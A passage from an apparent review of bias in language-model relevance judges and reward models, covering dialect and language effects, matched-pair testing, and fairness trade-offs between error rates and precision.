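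Word choice may also matter. Yu and colleagues took irrelevant passages and added a sentence that answered the query "do goldfish grow" without using its words: "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size". Most judges gave passages altered this way a 1 or a 2. A 2 is arguably right, since the rest of the passage is irrelevant, but a 1 means the judge missed the answer. Judges could also underrate what people write when they describe a problem in different words from the searcher's.

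An unjustified preference for formal writing can become a bias against a group if that group writes or needs informal documents more than others do, for example because no official source covers its problem. In-group assessors would then accept many posts that the judge rejects, and the judge's sensitivity would be lower for that group.

### Can one label suit a child and a physician?

If a child and a physician both search for "chickenpox rash", the child may need a simple page explaining the spots, while the physician may need a treatment guideline. The child might rate the simple page 3 and the guideline 0, and the physician might do the reverse. Averaging their ratings would give both pages a 1.5, a score that neither person gave to either page.

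A relevance label therefore belongs to a document and an information need, and the same query can express several needs. Balog and colleagues quote Soboroff's stronger view that relevance depends on "the entire cognitive state of the person", which changes during a search. Fixed labels can't fully capture that state, but a test collection can at least list the child's and the physician's needs separately and label documents for each.

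*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) used language models to write fuller descriptions of information needs, based on queries or a few human labels, and gave these to model judges. The judges then agreed with people more and accepted fewer documents, which reduced their usual tendency to accept too many. But if a model given only "chickenpox rash" always assumes an adult, its description could be clear and still exclude the child.

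If a child and a physician disagree about whether a document is relevant, and no one has recorded what the searcher needed, their disagreement is honest. A language model whose labels consistently match physicians' judgments in such cases has a perspective gap, even if every label is right for some searcher.

### Is equal treatment of dialects enough?

A judge could give any page the same grade whether it is written in British or American English, and so pass every matched-pair test for dialect. For the query "football results", the same judge could still accept pages about American football and reject pages about soccer.

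This judge treats the dialects equally, but it is unfair in what it counts as useful because it applies only the American idea of relevance. It has a perspective gap, and by the standard of British assessors its sensitivity is also low. A matched-pair test can't reveal this unfairness because both versions of each page are about the same sport.

A single set of labels that matched British assessors would also be unfair, because American users would then lose out. The judge needs information about which sport the searcher means, or researchers need to report its results separately for each group.

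### Why the criteria can conflict

Even when everyone agrees on what is relevant, a judge may be unable to satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. Suppose it labels 1,000 documents for each of two groups. Half of group A's documents are relevant, but only a fifth of group B's, perhaps because less has been written for group B. The judge has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both groups.

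| | Relevant documents accepted | Irrelevant documents accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accepted documents that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| Group B, same error rates | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 80% | 90% | 67% |
| Group B, stricter judge | 120 of 200 | 15 of 800 | 60% | 98% | 89% |

When the judge has equal error rates for both groups, its "relevant" labels are correct 89% of the time for group A and 67% for group B. Making the judge stricter for group B can make the label equally likely to be correct for both groups, but the judge then misses 40% of group B's relevant documents and only 20% of group A's.

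The share of accepted documents that are relevant is called precision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that links it to the error rates. If *p* is the share of all documents that are relevant, then

1 − specificity = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity but different values of *p*, their specificities must differ. For group B to have 89% precision at 90% specificity, the judge would need a sensitivity of 320%, which is impossible.

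Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The tool's maker replied that its high-risk ratings had equal precision, meaning they were equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of White defendants, so an imperfect tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

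Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for judges that give each item a probability. Applied to search, they asked for three things:

- Among documents to which the judge gives a 70% chance of relevance, 70% are relevant in each group, and likewise for every other probability.
- Relevant documents have the same average score in each group.
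- Irrelevant documents have the same average score in each group.

The first condition makes a group's average score equal to *p*, its share of relevant documents. If relevant documents average *x* and irrelevant ones average *y* in both groups, then

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*

This can hold for two different values of *p* only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the judge is always right. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the judge is perfect or the groups have equal shares of relevant documents. The result applies to human assessors as well as models.

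Such differences in relevance are common in search. According to Mohtadi and Demartini, assessors found 27% of the judged passages relevant in the 2019 Deep Learning track and 15% in the 2020 track. The share of relevant passages could easily differ as much between two user groups.

Some criteria can still be met together. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that groups can have equal sensitivity and equal precision if their specificities are allowed to differ. In the example, the judge would have to accept 160 relevant documents and only 20 irrelevant ones for group B, raising its specificity to 97.5%. The judge would need to be more accurate to do this, because being stricter would not be enough. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) adds that probabilities can mean the same thing for each group while the judge orders each group's items equally well. Even then, a ranking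 that mixes the groups may be unfair.

### Which criterion suits which use

Equal sensitivity and specificity across groups matter most when comparing search systems. With the rates in the example, a 10-percentage-point improvement in the share of relevant results would appear as 7 points for either group, provided the judge made mistakes at the same rates on each system's results. If sensitivity for group B were 60%, the same improvement would appear as only 5 points for that group, and a developer might overlook it. Analysts who know the sensitivity and specificity can correct for the difference.

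Equal precision matters more when labels are used as training examples. With equal error rates, 11% of group A's "relevant" examples would be wrong, compared with 33% of group B's, so a ranker would learn from less accurate examples for group B. A developer may still prefer to keep the extra relevant documents and pay in-group assessors to remove the wrong examples.

Advertising can call for either equal sensitivity or calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a woman who likes professional football, which has mostly male viewers. Giving her the same chance of seeing a football advertisement as an equally interested man requires equal sensitivity for women and men. An advertiser paying for each display may care more about calibration, which means that women and men with a predicted 5% chance of clicking both click 5% of the time. The case for equal sensitivity is stronger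 for job advertisements, where someone can lose an opportunity because of a missed match.

When a list mixes documents from several groups, it is most important to rule out a scale shift. For queries like "football results", which mean different things to different groups, equal error rates against a single set of labels are little evidence that the model is unbiased, because the choice of assessors has already determined which group's interpretation counts as correct.

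## Changing the dialect or the person named while the content stays the same

A judge may give low grades to posts in a minority dialect because of the dialect, or because those posts are shorter, vaguer or about other subjects. A matched-pair test can separate these explanations. The judge labels two versions of a text that differ only in dialect or in the person named. Both versions should get the same label, so a consistent difference must come from the feature that changed. The test compares the judge with itself, so it works even where no in-group assessor has labelled the texts, but when the labels differ, it doesn't show which one is right.

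### How a matched-pair test works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a judge gives forum posts lower grades in African American English than in the standard variety. They would take five steps:

1. Write each post in both dialects. Rules can do this automatically, for example by dropping "is" where speakers often drop it, but human translators usually produce more natural text.
2. Check that both versions mean the same, ideally by asking speakers of the dialect.
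3. Write a control version that changes about as many words without changing the dialect, for example by adding misspellings.
4. Have the judge grade every version several times, because many models give different answers to the same input.
5. Test whether the average difference between the dialects is larger than chance would produce.

For post *i*,

difference(*i*) = average grade of the standard version − average grade of the dialect version

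For *n* posts,

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √*n*

*t* = mean difference / standard error

With a few hundred posts, a judge that ignored dialect would produce a *t* above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty. If the differences across 400 posts have a mean of 0.12 of a grade and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04 and *t* is 3, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

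With enough posts, even a trivial difference passes this test, so researchers also report its size. A common measure is Cohen's *d*, which is 0.15 here and is calculated by dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation. The control shows how much of the difference is specific to dialect. If misspellings alone lower the grades by 0.09, dialect accounts for only the remaining 0.03.

For yes-or-no labels, researchers count the pairs in which the label changed. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs the judge accepts only the standard version 60 times and only the dialect version 30 times. If dialect had no effect on which version the judge favored, these 90 pairs would split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about twice in a thousand tests. A split of 45 to 45 would show no preference for either version, but the label would still have changed in 9% of pairs even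 though the content was the same.

Testing relevant and irrelevant posts separately also helps, because lower grades reduce the judge's sensitivity for the group on relevant posts but raise its specificity on irrelevant ones.

### What else can change a label

Dialect writing often contains unusual spellings, and spelling alone can change a judge's decision. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two named workers lacked stamina. Four judges decided whether each answer pointed to one person, the other or neither. Ryu and colleagues then corrupted the answers and counted how often each judge changed its decision. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed when the level of corruption was close to that of real text messages.

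| Judge | Typos | Informal spelling | Informal spelling with words such as "lah" and "yaar" | Typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 12.3 |

Typos changed Llama's answer from "neither" to a named person 240 times, and in the other direction only twice. A matched-pair test that used Llama as the judge and had no misspelled control could therefore show what looks like a strong dialect bias but is really a reaction to spelling. GPT-5.4 showed no clear direction, with 30 changes one way and 24 the other.

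The 3,822 answers came from only 42 questions with different names filled in, so they were not independent. Ryu and colleagues therefore also counted by question, with all three kinds of corruption combined. In 41 of the 42 questions, Llama moved towards a named person more often than away from one. The grammar never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how the judges would handle real dialect writing. It also didn't test relevance judgment.

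Length is another possible cause. Yu and colleagues found that relevance judges gave lower grades to shortened passages. When they had a model lengthen passages without changing their meaning, the grades of low-scoring passages rose, but those of highly relevant ones sometimes fell. They also compared active and passive rewrites, which affected the grades almost equally. Researchers who tested only the passive version might have blamed the passive voice for changes that came from rewriting in general, so this comparison is a useful template for a control.

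*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that judges respond strongly to words from the query appearing in a passage. If a query contains "feeling" and a dialect version of the passage has "feelin", the passage may score lower because the words no longer match. This would still harm dialect speakers, but the fix would be better spelling normalisation rather than less prejudice. To distinguish the effect of mismatched words from prejudice, researchers can leave the query's words unchanged in every version of the passage, or respell the same words in the control.

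### Stereotypes about the speaker

The matched-pair test has a forerunner in sociolinguistics, the matched guise experiment, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, and a second set of 2,000 tweets whose meanings did not match. They put each tweet into sentences such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. They used several such sentences because small changes in wording can alter a model's predictions.

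Hofmann and colleagues found that twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with negative traits. GPT-4's five strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When they asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top five associations were all positive and included "intelligent" and "brilliant".

The models also assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in the standard variety. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English texts and 22.8% with standard ones.

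Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more of this prejudice. Training on human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer, made models' explicit statements about African Americans more positive but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) repeated the test on later models with the same tweet pairs. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small OpenAI model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Each model rated each tweet five times, and the study used the most frequent rating. The models still rated the dialect tweets worse on average, and the gap grew when they saw both versions side by side, although not in every Llama model. Judges that choose between two documents may show more dialect bias than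 judges that grade one at a time.

The gap grew again when the prompt named the dialects. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models speak well of African Americans when asked openly, because that study named a racial group, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of speaking. Developers may have trained models to avoid racist statements without teaching them anything similar about dialects.

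Experiments in German point the same way. For *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker of German corrected the translations. Ten models then read both versions as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B" and assigned adjectives to the writers. For education, the bias score was

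bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean "uneducated" + share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean "educated" − 1

Random assignment gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and completely stereotyped assignment gives 1. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0. Testing the ten models on six traits, with the dialect either used or named, produced 120 results, and all but seven showed significant bias.

The models also made practical recommendations, such as which writer should apply for farm work and which for a job as a psychiatrist. On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 in this task, so about 95% of its decisions followed the stereotype. Within each model family, the larger model was usually more biased.

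Bui and colleagues also tested whether the models were only reacting to bad spelling. They altered each word of the standard texts with a probability of 50%, either changing a letter or deleting, inserting or replacing a word. For every trait except friendliness, all the models were more biased against real dialect than against this corrupted text, and most of the differences were significant. Hofmann and colleagues had likewise found that a general bias against nonstandard text did not fully explain their results.

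The German control is good evidence that models react to more than random errors, but it may have been too mild. It changed only about half the words, while a text in Low German or North Frisian can differ from standard German in most of its words. A stronger control would match the amount of change in each dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues and Bui and colleagues measured models' opinions of a writer, while Kondapally and colleagues had models rate the tweets themselves. None of them measured relevance, and a judge could rate a writer as uneducated but still grade the post as relevant. However, some prompts for relevance judges, including UMBRELA's, instruct the model to consider how trustworthy a passage is, so a low opinion of the writer could lower the grade.

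### Reward models and African American English

Reward models are closer to relevance judges, since they score how well an answer meets a request. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, which pairs each request with a preferred answer and a worse one. People chose some of the preferred answers, and RewardBench's makers chose others by assuming that the stronger model's answer was better.

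Mire and colleagues removed the programming questions, because rewriting code would break it, and used 20 rules to convert the other 1,843 requests and their answers into African American English. Ten rules change grammar, and speakers of the dialect had earlier judged each of these at least 91.4% accurate. The other ten change spelling to reflect pronunciation, and speakers had rated their output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

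A reward model is correct when it gives the preferred answer the higher score. All 17 models were correct less often in African American English, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. The largest drop was 7 points, from an accuracy of 82%. One model scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but reversed that order when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

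Both answers were in the same dialect, so the drop resembles a group error gap more than a scale shift.

To look for a scale shift, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of the same answer in both dialects. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, with Cohen's *d* between 0.44 and 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the dialect versions higher and two showed no clear preference.

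The tweets were an odd test for a reward model because they did not answer any request. The rewritten RewardBench answers contained errors such as "uploat" for "upload". Without a misspelled control, we cannot tell how much of the large difference came from dialect and how much from clumsy rewriting. We also should not assume that dialect always scores lower, because reward models' preference between dialects changed with the task in Yang's tests. The loss of accuracy is a firmer result, though clumsy rewriting could have contributed to that too.

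Mire and colleagues also found that when a request was in African American English, every model scored an answer in mainstream English above the same answer in the dialect. A developer who trained a chatbot with these scores would push it towards mainstream English. Speakers of the dialect may not all object, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used the standard variety. The preferences in RewardBench don't show which answers speakers prefer, because nobody asked them.

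### A direct test on relevance labels

The closest test of relevance judgments themselves comes from advertising. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (October 2026), Wang, Xu and three colleagues at Microsoft examined two models that judge whether an advertisement suits a query. GPT-4o labelled each pair good, fair or bad. The second model, a version of the small open model Qwen-7B that they had trained on 700,000 labelled examples, gave a probability that the advertisement was relevant.

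People rarely state their gender, race or age in a search, so Wang and colleagues wrote queries that did, such as "Jobs for female" and "Jobs for male", and paired them with real advertisements for jobs, homes and loans. They also wrote control queries that referred to the same group in other words, for example "women" instead of "females". These are Qwen-7B's scores for two job advertisements:

| Group named in the query | Engineering job | Nursing job |
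|---|---|---|
| Females | 0.270 | 0.871 |
| Women | 0.369 | 0.862 |
| Males | 0.867 | 0.246 |

Changing "females" to "women" moved the engineering score by 0.10 and the nursing score by 0.01, while changing "females" to "males" moved them by 0.60 and 0.63. The judge therefore responded far more to gender than to word choice.

The controls are less kind to some of the other comparisons:

| Group named in the query | Engineering job | Waiting job |
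|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.581 | 0.617 |
| Black people | 0.398 | 0.689 |
| African Americans | 0.423 | 0.603 |
| Young adults | 0.373 | 0.944 |
| People aged 22 to 35 | 0.893 | 0.933 |
| Middle-aged and older adults | 0.106 | 0.658 |

For the engineering job, both "Black people" and "African Americans" scored well below "White people". For the waiting job, "Black people" scored higher than "White people" but "African Americans" scored slightly lower, so there is no clear racial difference. The age scores show why a control is necessary. "Young adults" and "people aged 22 to 35" describe much the same group, yet their engineering scores differ by 0.52, about twice the difference between young adults and older adults.

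GPT-4o judged each pair ten times. The table shows how many of its labels were good, fair and bad, in that order.

| Advertisement | Query about females | Query about males |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering job | 0, 3, 7 | 1, 9, 0 |
| Nursing job | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Loan of up to $100,000 | 0, 10, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Small loan | 0, 10, 0 | 8, 2, 0 |

Both judges linked men with engineering and women with nursing, but for both loans GPT-4o favoured men while Qwen-7B scored women slightly higher. GPT-4o also rated queries about Black people more leniently than those about White people, including in some cases where a stereotype would not predict it. When the query changed from White to Black people, bad labels fell from eight to none for luxury houses and from eight to five for the engineering job.

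These results show that a judge's relevance labels can depend heavily on the group a query names, but not how often this happens. Wang and colleagues selected the GPT-4o cases because the differences were large, and each row concerns one advertisement. Running the judge ten times rules out chance in its answers about that advertisement, but doesn't test other engineering jobs. The researchers also report no control wording for GPT-4o, which might be as sensitive to phrasing as Qwen-7B was.

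Microsoft added undisclosed constants to Qwen-7B's published scores and perturbed GPT-4o's published counts to protect confidential information, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Both judges are also fairly old (GPT-4o dates from 2024) and may not represent current models.

### May "jobs for women" change what is relevant?

Wang and colleagues assume that an engineering job is equally relevant to "jobs for women" and "jobs for men", which isn't obvious. Someone who types "jobs for women" might want employers that specifically recruit women, or a training scheme for women returning to work. A general advertisement would then deserve a lower score for that query than for a plain search for jobs.

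This could explain a lower score for engineering, but it should lower the score for nursing too. If naming women legitimately cost every general job advertisement the same amount, the gap between men and women would be the same for both jobs, and subtracting one gap from the other would leave zero:

(males − females for engineering) − (males − females for nursing) = 0

The actual scores give

(0.867 − 0.270) − (0.246 − 0.871) = 1.222

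Replacing "females" with "women" still gives 1.114. The subtraction cancels any constant that Microsoft added to all the scores, so a narrower reading of the query can't explain why the judge reversed its ranking of the two jobs.

Two other explanations are possible. The nursing advertisement may have contained something that appealed specifically to women. Wang and colleagues published short descriptions of the advertisements rather than their text, so readers can't check this. The judge may also have learned that women are more likely to want nursing jobs. That could help predict clicks, but relevance depends on the need behind the query, and a woman looking for engineering work needs the engineering advertisement as much as a man does.

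In other cases a person's background does change what is relevant. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, give the example of sickle cell disease, which is more common in some groups than in others, so a page about it may be a better answer for a patient from a group with higher rates. The best way to settle such cases would be to ask assessors from the group in question what they would want from the query. Wang and colleagues report no human labels for their demographic queries.

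### The same advertisement in three languages

The language experiment used 2,000 query-advertisement pairs from real logs. Wang and colleagues translated them from English into Chinese and Finnish. They also gave GPT-4o the unchanged English pairs a second time to measure how often its judgments changed between runs. They ran each comparison ten times.

| GPT-4o's labels | English, repeated | Chinese | Finnish |
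|---|---|---|---|
| Same label as the original English | 94.6% | 83.7% | 81.8% |
| Labelled bad | 8.0% | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| Labelled bad or fair | 44.2% | 40.5% | 45.6% |

GPT-4o changed 5.4% of its labels when the same English input was run again. In Chinese, 16.3% of labels differed, and without the repeated English run, all of that difference would have looked like an effect of language. Subtracting the 5.4% due to the judge's randomness leaves about 11 percentage points for Chinese and 13 for Finnish.

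Less consistent labels were not always harsher. GPT-4o labelled fewer advertisements bad in Chinese than in English, and more in Finnish. Qwen-7B did the opposite, with average scores of 54.4% for Chinese, 66.7% for English and 71.3% for Finnish. Replacing one judge with the other could therefore reverse which language had the advantage.

Some of the changes may come from the translations. Wang and colleagues don't mention having speakers check them, and short advertisements are easy to translate badly. A fuller test would also include a version translated into Chinese and back into English, to show how much translation alone changes the labels.

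### Remedies for company names

The only bias Wang and colleagues tried to remedy was one between advertisers. In 2,000 retail advertisements whose queries named no company, they replaced the advertiser's name with the names of six retailers in turn. GPT-4o labelled 14.6% of the advertisements bad when they carried the name of Retailer A, a large and well-known company, and between 15.1% and 16.6% with the other five names. One other retailer received slightly more good labels than Retailer A, so fame alone does not explain the advantage.

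Wang and colleagues tested one remedy, hiding company names from the judge, on advertisements that people had labelled. When the query didn't mention a company, Qwen-7B was just as good at telling relevant advertisements from irrelevant ones without the names. When the query did mention one, the chance that it scored a relevant advertisement above an irrelevant one fell from 80.4% to 76.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by one or two points for both kinds of query, but the researchers ran that test only once.

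The other remedy changed Qwen-7B's training examples. Removing half of Retailer A's examples at random made little difference, and the retailer still had the second-highest score of the six. Removing half of its good and fair examples, while keeping all the bad ones, dropped it into a tie for third. The share of favourable examples seems to have mattered more than the total number.

Neither remedy carries over easily to groups of users. Hiding the word "women" in a query would make the scores for men and women equal, but it could also remove part of what the searcher needs. Rebalancing training labels looks more promising for queries that name a group, but such queries are rare in search logs, so developers would probably have to write the examples themselves. Wang and colleagues leave remedies for language and demographic bias to future work.

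### Dialect in search

Dialect can't be hidden the way a name can, and it affects search before a model judges the results. Tang and colleagues tested the effect on search with 4,999 health questions from a website where doctors answer patients. They made three versions of each question in African American English, using the same sets of rules as Mire and colleagues. Six retrievers, the programs that find documents for a query, then searched 112,165 doctors' replies for the one that answered the question.

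The score for each question was 1 divided by the position of the correct reply, so first place scored 1 and second place 0.5. All six retrievers scored lower on the dialect versions, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average. The gap barely changed when Tang and colleagues adjusted for how typical of the dialect each question's words were.

Some of the rewritten questions were strange. One contained "how might can that renal functions be monitored", which few people would write in any dialect, so the test probably overstates the effect of dialect, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore compared 647 real questions that a classifier had identified as African American English with a similar number in mainstream English. The average gap was about 1.7 times as large, and significant for five of the six retrievers. But the two sets of questions also differed in content. Words such as "she", "periods"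 and "baby" were more typical of the African American English set, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

Tang and colleagues measured where retrievers ranked a known answer. They left it to future work to have language models judge everything the retrievers found.

No published study appears to have used matched pairs to test how dialect in documents or queries affects relevance labels. Companies that check their judges beyond standard English tend to check other languages. For example, *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) reports results for users in France and Germany. Kendall's tau between search-quality scores based on the model's labels and those based on human labels was about 0.47, lower than for English. A judge could do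 well on standard German in such a check and still underrate text in Bavarian.

The missing test would not be hard to build, because TREC collections already contain thousands of passages with human relevance labels. Researchers could pay speakers of a dialect to rewrite a few hundred of these passages, add misspelled versions of the originals as a control, and have the judge grade all three versions.

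## Scores that shift from one language to another

Testing a judge across languages is easier than testing it across dialects, because professional translators can supply the matched texts. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), eight judges scored the same answers in 23 languages. The answers came from RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a worse one, and from professional translations of it into 22 other languages. The requests covered ordinary conversation, harder conversation, reasoning and safety. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores of the worse answers because they were more spread out than those of the preferred answers.

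Four of the judges were language models that followed written instructions and gave each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, whose scores have no fixed range, so the researchers rescaled these scores to make the models comparable. The table gives average scores for some of the languages.

| Language | Four prompted judges (1 to 5) | Four reward models (rescaled) |
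|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| German | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The prompted judges scored the same answers half a point higher in Hindi than in Italian. For each of the eight judges, the differences between languages were too large to explain by chance.

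Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was −0.81. A value of −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The correlation was weaker for the prompted judges.

The trend had exceptions. The reward models scored Indonesian below German, although Indonesian has much less text online. M-Prometheus, the only judge built specifically to evaluate many languages, gave the safety answers an average of 2.43 in English but 1.67 in Arabic and 1.76 in Hebrew. All 23 languages have at least a moderate amount of data by the classification Zhou and colleagues use, so the trend may not hold for languages with very little.

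The prompted judges read their instructions in the same language as the answer, so the translated instructions may have caused part of their shift. The translation can't have caused all of it, because the reward models received no instructions and still scored answers differently across languages.

Zhou and colleagues then tested two more judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, on the safety and harder conversation questions. Both again scored languages with less text more generously. Qwen3-32B's average scores on the safety questions differed by 1.28 points between the most and least generously scored languages. Both models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

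### Why the usual check misses the shift

Developers usually check a judge by its pairwise accuracy:

pairwise accuracy = pairs in which the preferred answer scores at least as high as the worse one / all pairs

Suppose a judge adds the same amount *b* to every score in one language. The difference within each pair stays the same:

(preferred + *b*) − (worse + *b*) = preferred − worse

Pairwise accuracy therefore can't detect a scale shift, in which a judge scores one group's texts higher overall but still orders them correctly. In the following example, a judge scores a better and a worse passage for each of four queries, and its scores are 0.5 higher in language B than in language A.

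| Query | Better passage, A | Worse passage, A | Better passage, B | Worse passage, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The better passage in each pair always scores higher, so pairwise accuracy is 100% in both languages. But if a search engine accepts every passage that scores above 3, it accepts three of the eight passages in language A, all of them the better passage in their pair. In language B it accepts seven of the eight, including three that are the worse passage in their pair.

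Zhou and colleagues measured the same effect with real scores. For each judge and type of request, they set one cut-off for all languages, at the middle of the scores in a separate set of answers. They then calculated each language's acceptance rate, the share of its answers that scored above the cut-off. For the reward models, acceptance rates on the harder conversation questions differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Even among languages where pairwise accuracy was above 95%, they differed by up to 34 points.

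Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model accepted 23% of the safety answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a modest difference. For the safety question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the preferred answer challenged the premise and the worse one accepted it. The model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but it gave the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the cut-off.

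The judges' average pairwise accuracy ranged from about 80% to 91%, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as above 90%. One reward model ordered only 56% of the Hebrew conversation pairs correctly, a failure that the usual check would have caught.

### Why unfamiliar languages might score higher

Scores can be higher in languages with less training text, even though models generally perform worse in them. Zhou and colleagues propose that a model is less able to tell good writing from bad in an unfamiliar language, and so applies a looser standard. To test this, they measured how improbable the answers were under each reward model's underlying language model. Their measure, total surprise, is the loss that Yang used for dialects, summed over all tokens instead of averaged.

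Languages with more surprising answers had higher average scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the four reward models together. For individual models it ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest value was not significant.

Total surprise depends on how many tokens an answer contains. For one Llama-based model, it averaged 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token was almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Nearly all of the difference came from the tokenizer splitting the Hebrew text into more pieces. Zhou and colleagues chose the total because surprise and the number of tokens both rise in an unfamiliar language and cancel out in the average. But the correlation would also appear if reward models gave higher scores to answers with more tokens.

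The averages per token are also implausibly high. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would average 11.8, so the calculation may contain an error.

Measures that don't use token probabilities provide better support. Zhou and colleagues had two of the prompted judges assess each answer five times, giving reasons each time, and measured how much the five assessments differed in meaning. Both judges tended to give higher scores in languages where their assessments varied more, with rank correlations of 0.68 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.65 for Llama 3.1.

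Uncertainty still leaves part of the shift unexplained. The researchers fitted this equation to the reward models' scores:

score = constant + β × total surprise + offset for the language + error

Adding the offsets significantly improved the fit in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and request type, so surprise does not explain the whole shift. Within single languages, the link between surprise and score also changed with the type of request. All four reward models tended to score more surprising answers higher on reasoning questions, but three of the four tended to score them lower in conversation. A general rule that uncertainty raises scores would not explain this reversal.

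The remaining offsets may come from the reward models' training examples. Zhou and colleagues recommend training these models on human preferences balanced across languages, but they did not test whether this would remove the offsets.

### Who is harmed by generous scores

When search results mix several languages, writers benefit if the model scores their language generously, because their pages move up the list and pages in other languages move down.

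People who search in a language whose scores are too high may be worse off. If every Hindi page gains half a point, more poor pages pass a fixed cut-off, and a filter for harmful content would let more of it through to Hindi speakers. The company could also miss the problem. Suppose Hindi and Italian assessors would both give the company's results an average of 3.0, while the judge gives 3.5 in Hindi and 3.0 in Italian. The company would conclude that its Hindi search was better and might spend its money on improving Italian search.

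The experiment in 23 languages doesn't prove that the Hindi scores were too high, since the English and Italian scores may have been too low. Only a comparison with the judgments of people who read the languages could settle this, and Zhou and colleagues did not make one.

Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, made such a comparison for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Six models wrote 126 texts, which three small open judges scored from 1 to 5. Three native speakers scored 100 of them. These are the average scores for the correctness of the language:

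| Model that wrote the texts | Native speakers | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.39 | 2.56 |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.04 | 2.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.24 | 2.58 |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | 3.82 | 2.56 |

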